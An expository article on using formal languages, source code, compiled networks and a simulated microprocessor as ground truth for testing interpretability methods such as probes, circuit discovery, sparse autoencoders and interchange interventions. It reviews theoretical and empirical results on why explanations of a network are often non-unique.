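# Formal Languages and Source Code as Ground Truth for Testing Interpretability Methods

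## What is being tested, and what is known in advance

Interpretability research tries to find out what a trained neural network has learned and how it turns inputs into outputs. Engineers choose a network's architecture, training data and training procedure, but not the final values of its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Reading through the weights teaches a person almost nothing, so researchers have built methods that produce explanations of parts of a trained network, for example that one layer tracks whether the subject of a sentence is plural.

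Nobody wrote the algorithm that a language model runs, so nobody can look up whether an explanation of it is right. This also undermines attempts to test the procedures used to vet explanations. *INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin et al., 2024) points out that such a procedure has to be shown to distinguish true explanations from false ones, and for the models that matter, nobody has a set of explanations known to be true.

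Researchers can fall back on indirect signs, such as whether an explanation looks sensible, but these can mislead. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, collect cases in which a convincing interpretation later turned out to be false. In one, people looked at the inputs that most strongly activated a given direction inside the language model BERT, and they read very different meanings into it depending on which dataset the inputs came from. Researchers can't safely rely on agreement between methods either, because methods often disagree. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) note in *XAI-Units* that popular methods for scoring the importance of inputs contradict each other on the same model.

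One way out is to test the methods where part of the answer is available beforehand, on artificial languages, games and computer programs.

### The methods and the interventions

Most of the networks in these tests are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or single symbols) and represents each one as a list of numbers, called activations. A stack of layers updates these activations one layer at a time. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the sequence, and a small network called an MLP, which transforms each position separately. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token.

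A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to read a chosen variable from a model's activations. To look for grammatical number, for example, a researcher runs thousands of sentences through the model, records the activations at one layer, labels each sentence singular or plural, and fits the probe. High accuracy on new sentences means that the information can be recovered from that layer, but not that the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, repeats this limit for several methods that only read activations.

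Input attribution gives each part of an input a score for its influence on one particular output. The simplest version alters a part and measures what happens. In the notation of Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, the importance of a component S of an input x is

e = f(x) − f(x \ S),

where f is the model's output and x \ S is the input with S altered by some fixed rule. Other attribution methods use gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each part of the input. All of them rank inputs, and none describes the steps between input and output.

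Circuit discovery tries to find those steps. It treats the network as a graph, with attention heads and MLPs as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges, and looks for a small subgraph, the circuit, that carries out a given behaviour. The algorithm ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) tries removing each edge in turn and keeps those whose removal damages the behaviour. Researchers then grade the circuit by its faithfulness, which is how well it reproduces the full network's behaviour when everything outside it is switched off. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour, so components outside the circuit usually contribute substantially.

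A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, addresses a different problem, which is that single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. It is a second network that learns to rewrite an activation vector h as a sum of fixed directions,

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ,

in which only a few of the coefficients z, called latents, differ from zero on any given input. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and a small number of active latents. Nothing in that objective mentions meaning. That each latent will stand for one feature of the text is a hope, and researchers have to test it separately.

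To find out whether a network relies on something a method has identified, researchers change the activations and observe the output. In an ablation, they remove part of the activations, or replace it with zeros, an average over many inputs, or noise, and let the rest of the network run as usual. If performance falls, that part was necessary for the behaviour. Ablating everything except that part tests whether it is sufficient.

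An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, is a more specific test. The researcher runs the model on one input, the base, but sets a chosen part of the activations to the values it takes on a second input, the source. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "the capital of France is". If some group of activations encodes the country, replacing their values with those from "the capital of Italy is" should change the answer from Paris to Rome. The swap detects only what differs between the two inputs. It misses a component that encodes that the answer must be a city, because that component has the same value in both runs.

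### Languages with exact rules

Unlike English, a formal language is a set of strings defined by exact rules, so anyone can decide without judgement whether a string belongs to it.

The simplest formal languages in common use are the regular languages, which a finite-state machine can recognise. The machine has a fixed number of states, moves between them as it reads each symbol, and accepts or rejects the string according to the state it ends in. Two states are enough to recognise the language of all strings with an even number of a's. Context-free grammars can describe more languages. Each grammar is a list of rules that replace a single symbol with a string, regardless of the surrounding symbols. A rule can reintroduce the symbol it replaced, so phrases can nest inside one another without limit. A machine that recognises such languages generally needs a stack, a memory that returns the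 most recently stored item first.

The Dyck language, the language of correctly nested brackets, is the standard example. With three bracket types, four rules generate it (ε is the empty string):

```
S → ( S ) S
S → [ S ] S
S → { S } S
S → ε
```

A probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG) assigns a probability to each rule. A computer can then sample any number of strings from the grammar, each with a parse tree that records which rules produced it. Suppose each bracket rule has probability 0.1 and the empty rule has probability 0.7. Generating `([{}])` uses three bracket rules once each and the empty rule four times, so the string's probability is 0.1³ × 0.7⁴, or about 0.00024.

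The same string shows how much the rules settle in advance:

| Position | Token | Depth after the token | Stack top after the token | Partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `(` | 1 | `(` | 6 |
| 2 | `[` | 2 | `[` | 5 |
| 3 | `{` | 3 | `{` | 4 |
| 4 | `}` | 2 | `[` | 3 |
| 5 | `]` | 1 | `(` | 2 |
| 6 | `)` | 0 | none | 1 |

Depth is the number of brackets still open, and the stack top is the most recent of these. After position 3, a depth of 3 means three closing brackets must still come, and a stack top of `{` means the next closing bracket has to be `}`. A short program can compute both variables at every position of every string, so researchers have exact labels for a probe and exact predictions for an intervention.

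Dyck-k is the version with k bracket types, and Dyck-(k,m) also limits the depth to m. The limit makes the language regular, because a finite-state machine could have one state for every possible stack. For three bracket types and a maximum depth of three, that takes 40 states. For Dyck-(20,10), the baseline setting in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026), it takes almost eleven trillion. The paper's largest network for that language has 135,424 parameters, far too few for a table with a row per state, so it must use the nesting in some more compact way, which the grammar does not specify.

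Programming languages offer the same exactness in text that people write for practical purposes, and they add something that brackets lack. Take three lines of Python:

```
x = 2
y = x + 3
x = y * x
```

The language's parser turns this text into a parse tree, in which the third line is an assignment with x as its target and the product of y and x as its value. The interpreter runs the program, and a researcher can record the execution trace, which is the state after every line: x is 2; then x is 2 and y is 5; then x is 10 and y is 5. The numbers 5 and 10 do not appear in the text. A researcher can therefore ask whether a model trained on code represents a program's structure, and also whether it represents what the program does when it runs.

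### Known data source and known mechanism

A researcher who trains a network on Dyck strings knows exactly what process generated the strings but does not know, at the outset, how the trained network handles them. In this case, only the data source is known. A known mechanism is a stronger form of ground truth, in which the network's internal computation is known because someone wrote it by hand, compiled it from a program or enforced it during training.

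Even when a task is very simple, knowing it completely may not reveal how a network performs it. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. A person might do such sums with ordinary carrying, but the network had found a method based on Fourier transforms. Researchers understood this method only afterwards, and would not have known to look for it from the task alone.

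Miró-Nicolau and colleagues make a similar distinction for models that classify images, tables and time series. Ground truth for an explanation can mean the features that determine the label in the process that generated the data, or the features that influence the model's prediction, even if the model has learned a spurious correlation. For example, in a set of artificial bird pictures, beak shape alone might determine the species but correlate with wing colour in the training set. A method that highlights the wing would be wrong about what determines the species but could be right about what the network uses. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues adopt the model-based definition and measure influence by altering inputs. This shows which inputs matter to the model but not how the model processes them, so the mechanism remains unknown.

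Sharma and colleagues, for example, used a known data source. They trained transformers with two layers and one attention head per layer on 10,000 bracket sequences, and the networks learned to match brackets at least ten positions apart with 98.2% to 100% accuracy. The researchers could compute the true depth and stack top for every token, but they still needed ablations and patching to investigate whether the networks relied on either.

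Lee and colleagues wrote several networks by hand, so their mechanisms are known in advance. One of these networks computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of the inputs and then applies the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities. Its weights make certain inputs add the same amount c to every score. Softmax divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials, so the factor e^c cancels, and those inputs cannot affect the probabilities. An attribution method that assigns them importance when explaining the prediction must be wrong. Tests of this sort, which the team compares to unit tests in software engineering, also exposed a discrepancy in how a popular attribution library implements one of its methods. For transformers, a tool called Tracr produces networks with known mechanisms by compiling short programs into weights.

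The difference matters most when a method fails. If a probe cannot find nesting depth in a transformer trained on brackets, the probe may be too weak, or the network may never have computed depth. If the network was written by hand to compute depth, only the first explanation is possible. A success is also ambiguous when only the data source is known, because the probe may have found a variable that the network does not use.

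A serious drawback of handwritten and compiled networks is that they don't look much like trained ones. Most of the weights in Tracr's output, for example, are zero. Semi-synthetic models are a compromise. The transformers in Gupta and colleagues' InterpBench collection learned by gradient descent, but with a loss that forced them to implement a circuit chosen in advance. Their weights are more natural, but some doubt about realism remains because ordinary training doesn't include such a loss.

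Barez and colleagues list it as an open problem whether mechanistic explanations have an objective ground truth at all, because several descriptions at different levels of abstraction can fit one behaviour. A compiled network has an authoritative description at the level of its source program, but a method could return a true, more detailed description that matches no line of that program.

### A microprocessor as a test subject

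Neuroscientists faced this problem first. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) analysed the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers understand at every level, as if it were a brain. The Apple I used this processor, and the Atari games console used a near-identical version. An earlier project had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed the wiring of its 3,510 transistors accurately enough for a simulation to run real games. Jonas and Kording simulated the start of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and recorded the state of every transistor.

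They also knew what a good answer would look like. The processor fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it, and the decoded signals switch on other units, such as the arithmetic unit that adds the contents of two registers. That unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Undergraduate computer science students learn this account.

The lesion study was effectively an ablation. Jonas and Kording forced each transistor in turn to stay on and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. This stopped every game for 1,560 transistors and made no difference for 1,565. Another 186 each stopped exactly one game. These transistors implement small general-purpose functions, and we can learn little about what they do from which games depend on them. The measurement was sound, since Donkey Kong does not start without certain transistors, but it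 is a mistake to follow the usual reasoning and label those "Donkey Kong transistors". It is just as easy to make this mistake after ablating an attention head.

Other analyses went wrong in other ways. Some transistors switched at rates that closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, but none of the five examples that Jonas and Kording displayed had a direct role in setting it. Activity averaged over regions of the chip showed rhythms much like those of brain tissue, but these rhythms were by-products of the computation. Granger causality, a statistical test for which regions influence which, correctly detected that the registers affect the accumulator, the register that holds running results. But it missed the influence in the opposite direction in Pitfall, and in Donkey Kong it indicated communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently.

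The method in the study most similar to a sparse autoencoder was non-negative matrix factorisation, which describes the activity of all the transistors as a mixture of components, in this case six. Jonas and Kording compared the components with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. One component followed the chip's clock, another the opposite phase of the clock, and a third the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. The chip does use all three signals, but knowing them does not explain how the processor executes an instruction.

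How badly this reflects on the methods depends on the standard. Jonas and Kording set no numerical pass mark. They judged each result by how far it brought them towards the textbook account, and a reader with a lower standard could credit the methods with several true findings. The chip also only booted three games, which exercised a narrow range of its functions. Jonas and Kording thought the lesions would have meant far more if they could have controlled exactly which code was running. Researchers who work with formal languages have that kind of control over the input. For instance, the strings `([{}])` and `(({}))` have the same depth at every position and differ only in the type of one pair, so any change in a network's activations between them must come from bracket type.

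## Theory: why knowing the grammar does not fix the mechanism

A person checking by hand whether brackets match would probably keep a stack of the open ones. A transformer could do much the same with an attention head that always puts most of its weight on the latest bracket still open, and earlier studies had found heads with roughly this pattern. However, a network that has learned the grammar need not show it. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) proved that a network can predict brackets perfectly without the pattern. By myopic methods they mean those that examine one part of a network, such as an attention pattern or a weight matrix, in isolation.

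### The balance condition

Wen and colleagues analysed two-layer transformers that read a prefix of a Dyck-(k,m) string and predict the next bracket. In these randomly generated strings, each bracket opens a new pair with probability q and otherwise closes the latest open one, except that it must open a pair at depth 0 and close one at depth m. The best possible prediction therefore depends only on the depth and the top of the stack.

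The analysis assumes a "minimal" first layer, whose output for each bracket x is a list of numbers e(x) that depends only on the bracket's type and depth. This assumption is strong, but it doesn't weaken the conclusion, because an unrestricted network has at least as many ways to solve the task.

In the second layer, attention gives every position a score. If y is the last bracket the network has read, the score of bracket x is

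score(x, y) = e(x)ᵀ Kᵀ Q e(y),

where K and Q are matrices of learned weights and ᵀ marks a transpose, so that the whole product is a single number. The attention weight of x is proportional to the exponential of its score. The head multiplies each weight by a vector V e(x), called the value of x, where V is a third learned matrix, and adds up the results. Layer normalisation then subtracts the mean of the sum's entries and rescales it to length one, so only its direction reaches the MLP.

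The balance condition is

(e(o) − e(c))ᵀ Kᵀ Q (e(y₁) − e(y₂)) = 0.

Here o is any opening bracket and c is its partner, which has the same type and a depth one lower. The symbols y₁ and y₂ stand for any two closing brackets that could come last while at least one bracket is still open. In terms of scores, the condition is

score(o, y₁) − score(c, y₁) = score(o, y₂) − score(c, y₂).

An opening bracket may receive more or less weight than its matching closing bracket, but the ratio between the two weights must be the same regardless of which closing bracket came last.

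Wen and colleagues proved that every network of this kind that predicts optimally at all lengths satisfies the condition, as long as every bracket's value is non-zero after the mean is subtracted. They also proved a partial converse. If the first layer's outputs are linearly independent and satisfy the condition, some choice of V and a six-layer MLP gives optimal predictions. Both proofs use squared error as the training loss, whereas language models normally use cross-entropy.

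### Why matched pairs have to cancel

The proof that balance is necessary resembles the pumping lemma, by which every sufficiently long string in a regular language contains a section that one can repeat any number of times, and the string will still belong to the language. In a bracket string, a matched pair is such a section. Inserting `[]` into `([]` gives `([][]`, and the correct predictions for the next bracket stay the same.

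Let v be the sum of the weighted values in the original prefix and s the joint contribution of one inserted pair. After n insertions, the sum is v + ns, and normalisation turns it into

(v + ns) / ‖v + ns‖.

If s is not zero, this vector approaches s/‖s‖ as n grows, and v drops out. But v held the only information about which bracket is still open, since the last token is a closing bracket and does not reveal it. The prefixes `([][]…[]` and `{[][]…[]` would end up with the same prediction, although one needs `)` and the other needs `}`. In a network that is right at every length, s must therefore be zero:

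exp(score(o, y)) V e(o) + exp(score(c, y)) V e(c) = 0,

leaving aside the subtraction of the mean. The values V e(o) and V e(c) do not depend on the last token y. The ratio of the two exponentials cannot depend on it either, and that is the balance condition.

### Solving the task with uniform attention

The simplest way to satisfy the condition is to set K and Q to zero. Every score is then zero, so every position receives the same weight. Wen and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer with this uniform attention can generate bracket strings of any length if a start marker precedes the string.

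The first layer only has to count. Averaging +1 for each opening bracket and −1 for each closing bracket gives the depth divided by the number of positions, and the start marker provides a fixed reference from which the network can recover the depth itself. In the second layer, each opening bracket of a given type and depth has a direction of its own as its value, and its partner has the exact opposite. Take the prefix `([]{`, and call the directions p for `(` at depth 1, r for `[` at depth 2 and u for `{` at depth 2:

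| Token | Depth after the token | Value | Sum so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `(` | 1 | +p | p |
| `[` | 2 | +r | p + r |
| `]` | 1 | −r | p |
| `{` | 2 | +u | p + u |

After `([]`, the head has averaged four positions and its output is p/4, which normalisation rescales to p. The MLP also receives the type and depth of the last token, because a residual connection adds the layer's input to the attention output. The depth is 1 and the bracket open at depth 1 is `(`, so the next closing bracket must be `)`.

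After `([]{`, the matched pair still contributes nothing, so only the two open brackets remain in the sum. The last token is the stack top, so the network doesn't need attention to find it. That is why the proof of necessity deals only with prefixes that end in a closing bracket. If `}` comes next, its value −u cancels u, and the sum returns to p. At every step, attention weights all positions equally.

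Uniform attention is one of many solutions. Suppose K and Q give `[` three times the weight of `]`. The pair still cancels if the value of `]` is −3r, so a very different attention pattern produces the same predictions.

The theorem still allows these networks to represent the top of the stack. In Wen and colleagues' construction, the MLP computes which type of bracket is open at the current depth, and a probe in the right place could recover that type. A researcher who looked only at the attention weights would see no trace of this computation.

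### What training produces

We can't infer from a construction on paper which mechanism training will produce. Wen and colleagues trained transformers with two layers and one head on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and a maximum depth of four. On new strings of the same kind, every transformer predicted the closing bracket correctly at least 97% of the time. Their attention was typically not stack-like, and it varied with the position encoding and the random starting weights. Networks with attention fixed to be uniform scored above 99%.

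To measure the variation, the team trained each architecture from 40 random starts and compared the attention patterns on the prefix `[[[[]]]](((())))`. The average squared difference between two networks' patterns was 2.20 with a position encoding and 2.27 without one, not far below the 2.85 for patterns drawn at random. It fell to 0.24 when the team imposed a minimal first layer with one encoding of type and depth. Constraining the architecture can therefore make training much more consistent, but most patterns still did not resemble a stack when the team tried different encodings and learning rates.

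A second theorem extends the balance condition to nearly optimal networks. It limits what a matched pair can leave behind to an amount proportional to 1/N for strings of length N. But the theorem requires a loss below (q(1−q)/k²)ᴺ times a small constant. For the language in the experiments, that factor is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁰ at 33 brackets, the shortest length the theorem covers. Ordinary training does not come close to a loss that low, so the evidence that real networks behave this way comes from the experiments.

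Some of the experiments do support the condition. The trained networks did much worse on prefixes of 400 to 500 brackets, and among networks with a minimal first layer, the least balanced tended to do worst. The researchers then added a penalty for any change in the predictions when matched pairs are placed in front of a string. This made the networks more balanced and more accurate on long prefixes. Balance depends on the first layer's outputs and on K, Q and V together, so the attention pattern alone is not enough to measure it.

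Inspecting weights instead of attention has a similar problem. Wen and colleagues considered a large transformer with random weights and four times as many layers as a smaller target. With high probability, the large network can be made to closely approximate the target by setting some of its weights to zero. The large network has so much spare capacity that, for any of its weight matrices, one can produce two networks that share that matrix exactly but compute different functions. Networks made this way are not trained, so the result concerns what a single matrix could reveal in principle.

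Attention patterns that look meaningful can also mislead. One single-layer network learned to copy its input with over 90% accuracy while attending almost entirely to closing brackets. This pattern is irrelevant to copying, which the residual connection can do without attention.

Wen and colleagues limit their claim. They count a pattern as interpretable if it is stack-like, and they accept that such patterns can emerge in training. They prove which solutions exist but leave open how the architecture and the optimiser favour some over others. They also see no conflict with research that works out the circuits of one particular trained network.

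### Features without labels

The same difficulty affects methods that look for meaningful variables in data without labels for those variables. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if only one value of it fits the evidence. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) asked whether a method that is given only images can recover the independent factors that produced them, such as an object's size and position.

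Suppose size z₁ and position z₂ are independent standard normal variables. Then the mixtures (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2 are also independent standard normal variables. A generator that starts from the mixtures and unmixes them before drawing produces the same images with the same frequencies, so the images alone cannot be used to determine which pair of factors the generator started from. Locatello and colleagues proved that infinitely many such mixtures exist for any two or more independent factors with a continuous distribution, normal or not.

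Their theorem covers arbitrary generating processes. A method can still succeed if its built-in assumptions happen to suit the data, so they also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven data sets. The random seed and the settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no way to identify the good models without the true labels. Data from a formal language come with those labels, so researchers can check whether a method's assumptions suit the data. A sparse autoencoder builds in one such assumption by favouring a small number of active latents.

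### One network, many explanations

Many networks can solve one task, and even a single trained network can have many explanations, so studying just one network does not remove the ambiguity. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network small enough to examine exhaustively. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

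They first searched for circuits and then tried to interpret them. They found 85 circuits that compute XOR perfectly on their own, each with an average of about 536 ways to assign logic gates to its neurons that were consistent with the neurons' activations. They then worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that could hold the intermediate values. They scored each match by its interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interchange interventions after which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. Both algorithms reached a perfect score, with 159 different mappings in total.

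These totals somewhat exaggerate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they only place the same algorithm in different neurons, and only 56 different XOR formulas fit within the depth they allowed. Still, as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median count rose steeply, from 38 to 910,000 for the search that began with circuits and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that began with algorithms. Training a network on several logic gates at once lowered the counts, but only up to about four gates.

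Choosing the smallest faithful circuit can still leave more than one candidate, as a small example in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows. Two nodes A and B each copy an input X, which is 0 or 1, and the output is "A or B". Switching off either node leaves the output equal to X. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} are therefore all faithful, and {A} and {B} tie for the smallest. Intervening on single nodes in the full network distinguishes the three circuits. Forcing A to 1 makes the output 1 even when X is 0, which the circuit {B} cannot reproduce. Forcing A to 0 leaves the output equal to X, but the circuit {A} then always outputs 0. Only {A, B} matches the full network under every such intervention.

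Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may differ from toy networks, but argue that anyone who believes the problem disappears with scale has to demonstrate it. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, has since looked for the problem in three pretrained language models of one to two billion parameters. The models answered questions that need two steps, such as one that leads from The Lion King to Simba and then to Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their values with those from a simpler question that asks only for the first step (Simba, in this example). In most cases, the model then preferred the intermediate answer.

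Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. The full group changed the model's preferred answer in 28 cases. In 17 of these, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. Such pairs were more common when the model was less confident, but Yavuz chose the confidence cut-off after seeing some of the results. The count also relies on the model's scores for the two answers, and Yavuz did not check the separate subsets by having the model write out its reply. The result shows redundancy within small groups of neurons, but it is weaker evidence about whether entire algorithms are interchangeable.

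### Maps that are too flexible

A network doesn't have to store a variable in particular neurons, so researchers often use an alignment map, a reversible function that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates. They perform the interchange intervention in those coordinates and then convert the result back. Most studies use a linear map, in effect a rotation.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a restriction on the map, the test is empty. Any algorithm for a task can then achieve a perfect match with any network that solves it. The theorem makes five assumptions:

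- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- No layer loses any information about the input.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to accommodate the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. If the activations still determine the input, a sufficiently complicated map can recover it, run the algorithm and choose activations that lead to the output the algorithm predicts. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

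Their experiments suggest that the danger also arises in practice. On a small network that compares two pairs of inputs, linear maps matched the expected algorithm well in the early layers but much less well in the third. Non-linear maps matched it almost perfectly in every layer. Another experiment used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a language model should complete with "Juana". Non-linear maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on language models with random weights, which cannot do the task.

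However, maps for one algorithm in the comparison task never scored much above 50%, probably because they were too small, and maps trained on sentences with one set of names did badly on sentences with other names. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. Testing on inputs that differ systematically from those used to fit the map should therefore expose some false matches.

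### Narrowing the choice

An obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps, but these may miss variables that networks encode non-linearly, and there is good evidence that some variables are encoded that way. In the largest language model that Sutter and colleagues tested, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while the most flexible maps scored almost perfectly from the start. This makes linear maps look more informative, but the team could not support that intuition with a formal argument.

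Another remedy is to test more than the final output. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose four axioms that compare an explanation with a network step by step. Suppose that the network's components turn an input x into activations a₁, a₂ and so on, and finally into the output t(x). The explanation is a program with the same number of steps h₁, h₂ and so on. When it runs by itself on x, it passes through the states s₁, s₂ and so on. A function αᵢ translates the network's activations after component i into the program's terms, and γᵢ translates in the other direction. Let restᵢ be the part of the network after component i. Each equation has to hold at every step i with probability at least 1 − ε over the inputs:

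| Axiom | Condition |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | αᵢ(aᵢ) = sᵢ |
| Component equivalence | αᵢ(aᵢ) = hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(aᵢ₋₁)) |
| Prefix replaceability | restᵢ(γᵢ(sᵢ)) = t(x) |
| Component replaceability | restᵢ(γᵢ(hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(aᵢ₋₁)))) = t(x) |

The component axioms test each step of the explanation separately, using correct input from the network. The prefix axioms test the explanation as it runs from the beginning, so errors can accumulate. An explanation can therefore pass the component tests and still fail the prefix tests. If each of 20 steps is wrong on 5% of inputs, the whole chain could be wrong on every input.

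Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a transformer that decides whether a logical formula with five variables can be true. In their explanation, the first layer parses the formula into clauses, and 34 neurons in the second layer check it against particular assignments of true and false to the variables. They wrote two descriptions of those neurons. The simpler one failed to match the network's internal state on about 31% of formulas, and the more detailed one on about 18%. But when they replaced the neurons with each description, the simpler one changed the network's answer on only 0.3% of formulas, and the detailed one on 1.3%. The simpler description would therefore have scored better on a test of outputs alone, even though it was less accurate about the network's internal state.

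Under the axioms, the analyst still chooses how to divide the network, how to translate between the two sets of terms, and when two states count as equal. On the modular addition network that uses Fourier transforms, the published explanation passed perfectly when states with the same later effects counted as equal. When Palumbo and colleagues instead rounded the values to one decimal place, the second step failed completely. They regard the axioms as necessary for a valid explanation but perhaps not always sufficient. A very flexible αᵢ could also bring back the problem that Sutter and colleagues identified, so the maps still need to be restricted.

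Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use verification software to prove that a circuit stays close to the full network across a continuous region of inputs, rather than testing it on sampled inputs. On image models, they found that tiny changes to the input could break circuits that had passed sampling-based tests. They also distinguish four degrees of minimality. In their toy example, six nodes jointly compute a function that one of them already computes alone. Five different circuits are faithful and contain no smaller faithful circuit. The strictest criterion, which requires the fewest possible nodes, selects only one of these circuits, and it leaves out five nodes that are also active in the network.

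Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply verification to sparse autoencoders and to transcoders, which imitate an MLP using a few active features. Despite its title, the paper contains no proof that interpretation is impossible. It asks how far these substitutes can stray from the model they stand in for. A substitute is δ-equivalent to the model at a given layer if, for all activations h in a specified set,

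‖h − SAE(h)‖∞ ≤ δ or, for a transcoder, ‖MLP(h) − TC(h)‖∞ ≤ δ,

where ‖·‖∞ is the largest absolute value of any entry. The set is meant to cover the activations that arise when synonyms replace words in a sentence. The verifier proves an upper bound on the smallest valid δ, and a search for bad cases gives a lower bound.

For GPT-2, both bounds grew in later layers, so the verifier's caution does not fully explain the gap there. Retraining one autoencoder with verification in mind cut the certified bound by about 90%. These guarantees apply to one layer at a time, because verifiers cannot yet follow a set of inputs through a whole language model. Ladner and Althoff instead build the set separately at each layer from the activations of altered sentences. Even after retraining, they could prove survival under the substitutions for only two or three of the 20 most active features. Some of that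 instability probably comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-token prediction in 21% of cases when a single word was replaced with a synonym.

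## Bracket languages: is a variable present, and is it used?

Wen and colleagues proved that several mechanisms can solve a bracket language, so a researcher has to examine a particular network to find out which one it has learned. Probes can show whether the network's activations contain the depth and the stack top, and interventions can show whether its predictions depend on them.

### Fitting a probe and checking it

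To probe for depth, a researcher labels the activation vector h at each position with the true depth. A linear probe predicts

depth ≈ w · h + b,

and training chooses the weights w and the constant b that minimise the squared error. The stack top is a category rather than a number, so its probe computes one such weighted sum for each bracket type and picks the type with the highest.

High accuracy does not prove that the network computed the variable, because a powerful probe might compute it from raw information about the tokens in h. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure this risk. In one of its examples, part-of-speech tagging, a probe assigns each word one of 45 categories, such as singular noun. The control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random category and keeps it the same wherever the word occurs. The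 network cannot have learned these random assignments, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its category. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real categories and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Its 0.1-point advantage on the real categories may therefore come from its greater ability to memorise. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and barely reduced accuracy on the real categories. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second,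 perhaps because word identity is easier to read from the first.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such a control task barely resembles language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives it a single category, so the best possible model only memorises. Brackets would make this problem worse, because Dyck-20 has just 40 tokens and any probe that can tell them apart could memorise the whole control task.

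The studies of bracket languages below that use a control randomise the depth labels instead. A probe trained on random labels learns nothing that generalises to new strings, so it can do little better than guess common depths. Selectivity then measures how much the real probe improves on guessing, rather than how much the probe could memorise. This matters less for linear probes, which are too simple to count brackets themselves. But Jiang (2026) points out in *Refit the Probe* that depth is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. A linear probe can therefore recover depth from any activations that contain these two counts, even if the network never subtracts one from the other.

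A network may also encode a variable that its task does not require. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained a network to decide whether two strings of a's and b's begin with the same letter, after inserting a c at a random place in half of the strings. The c was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could detect it from the network's activations well above chance. Narrower networks encoded it less, which suggests that networks retain irrelevant information when they have spare capacity. No control task can reveal that the variable is unnecessary, because the probe correctly detects what the activations contain.

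### Counting interleaved brackets

In a Dyck language with several bracket types, `([)]` is invalid because the pairs cross. Shuffle-k allows crossing. It consists of all strings made by interleaving k strings of correctly nested brackets, each with its own bracket type, so each type must balance separately. `([)]` belongs to Shuffle-2, but `])[(` does not, because it closes brackets before opening them.

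A machine can recognise Shuffle-k with one counter per bracket type, which is why such languages are called counter languages. Each counter goes up at an opening bracket and down at a closing one, and it must never fall below zero. The following table shows the two counters for `([)]`, along with the tokens that may come next:

| Token | Depth of round brackets | Depth of square brackets | Valid next tokens |
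|---|---|---|---|
| `(` | 1 | 0 | `(` `[` `)` |
| `[` | 1 | 1 | `(` `[` `)` `]` |
| `)` | 0 | 1 | `(` `[` `]` |
| `]` | 0 | 0 | `(` `[` |

An opening bracket is always valid, and a closing bracket is valid exactly when the depth of its own type is above zero.

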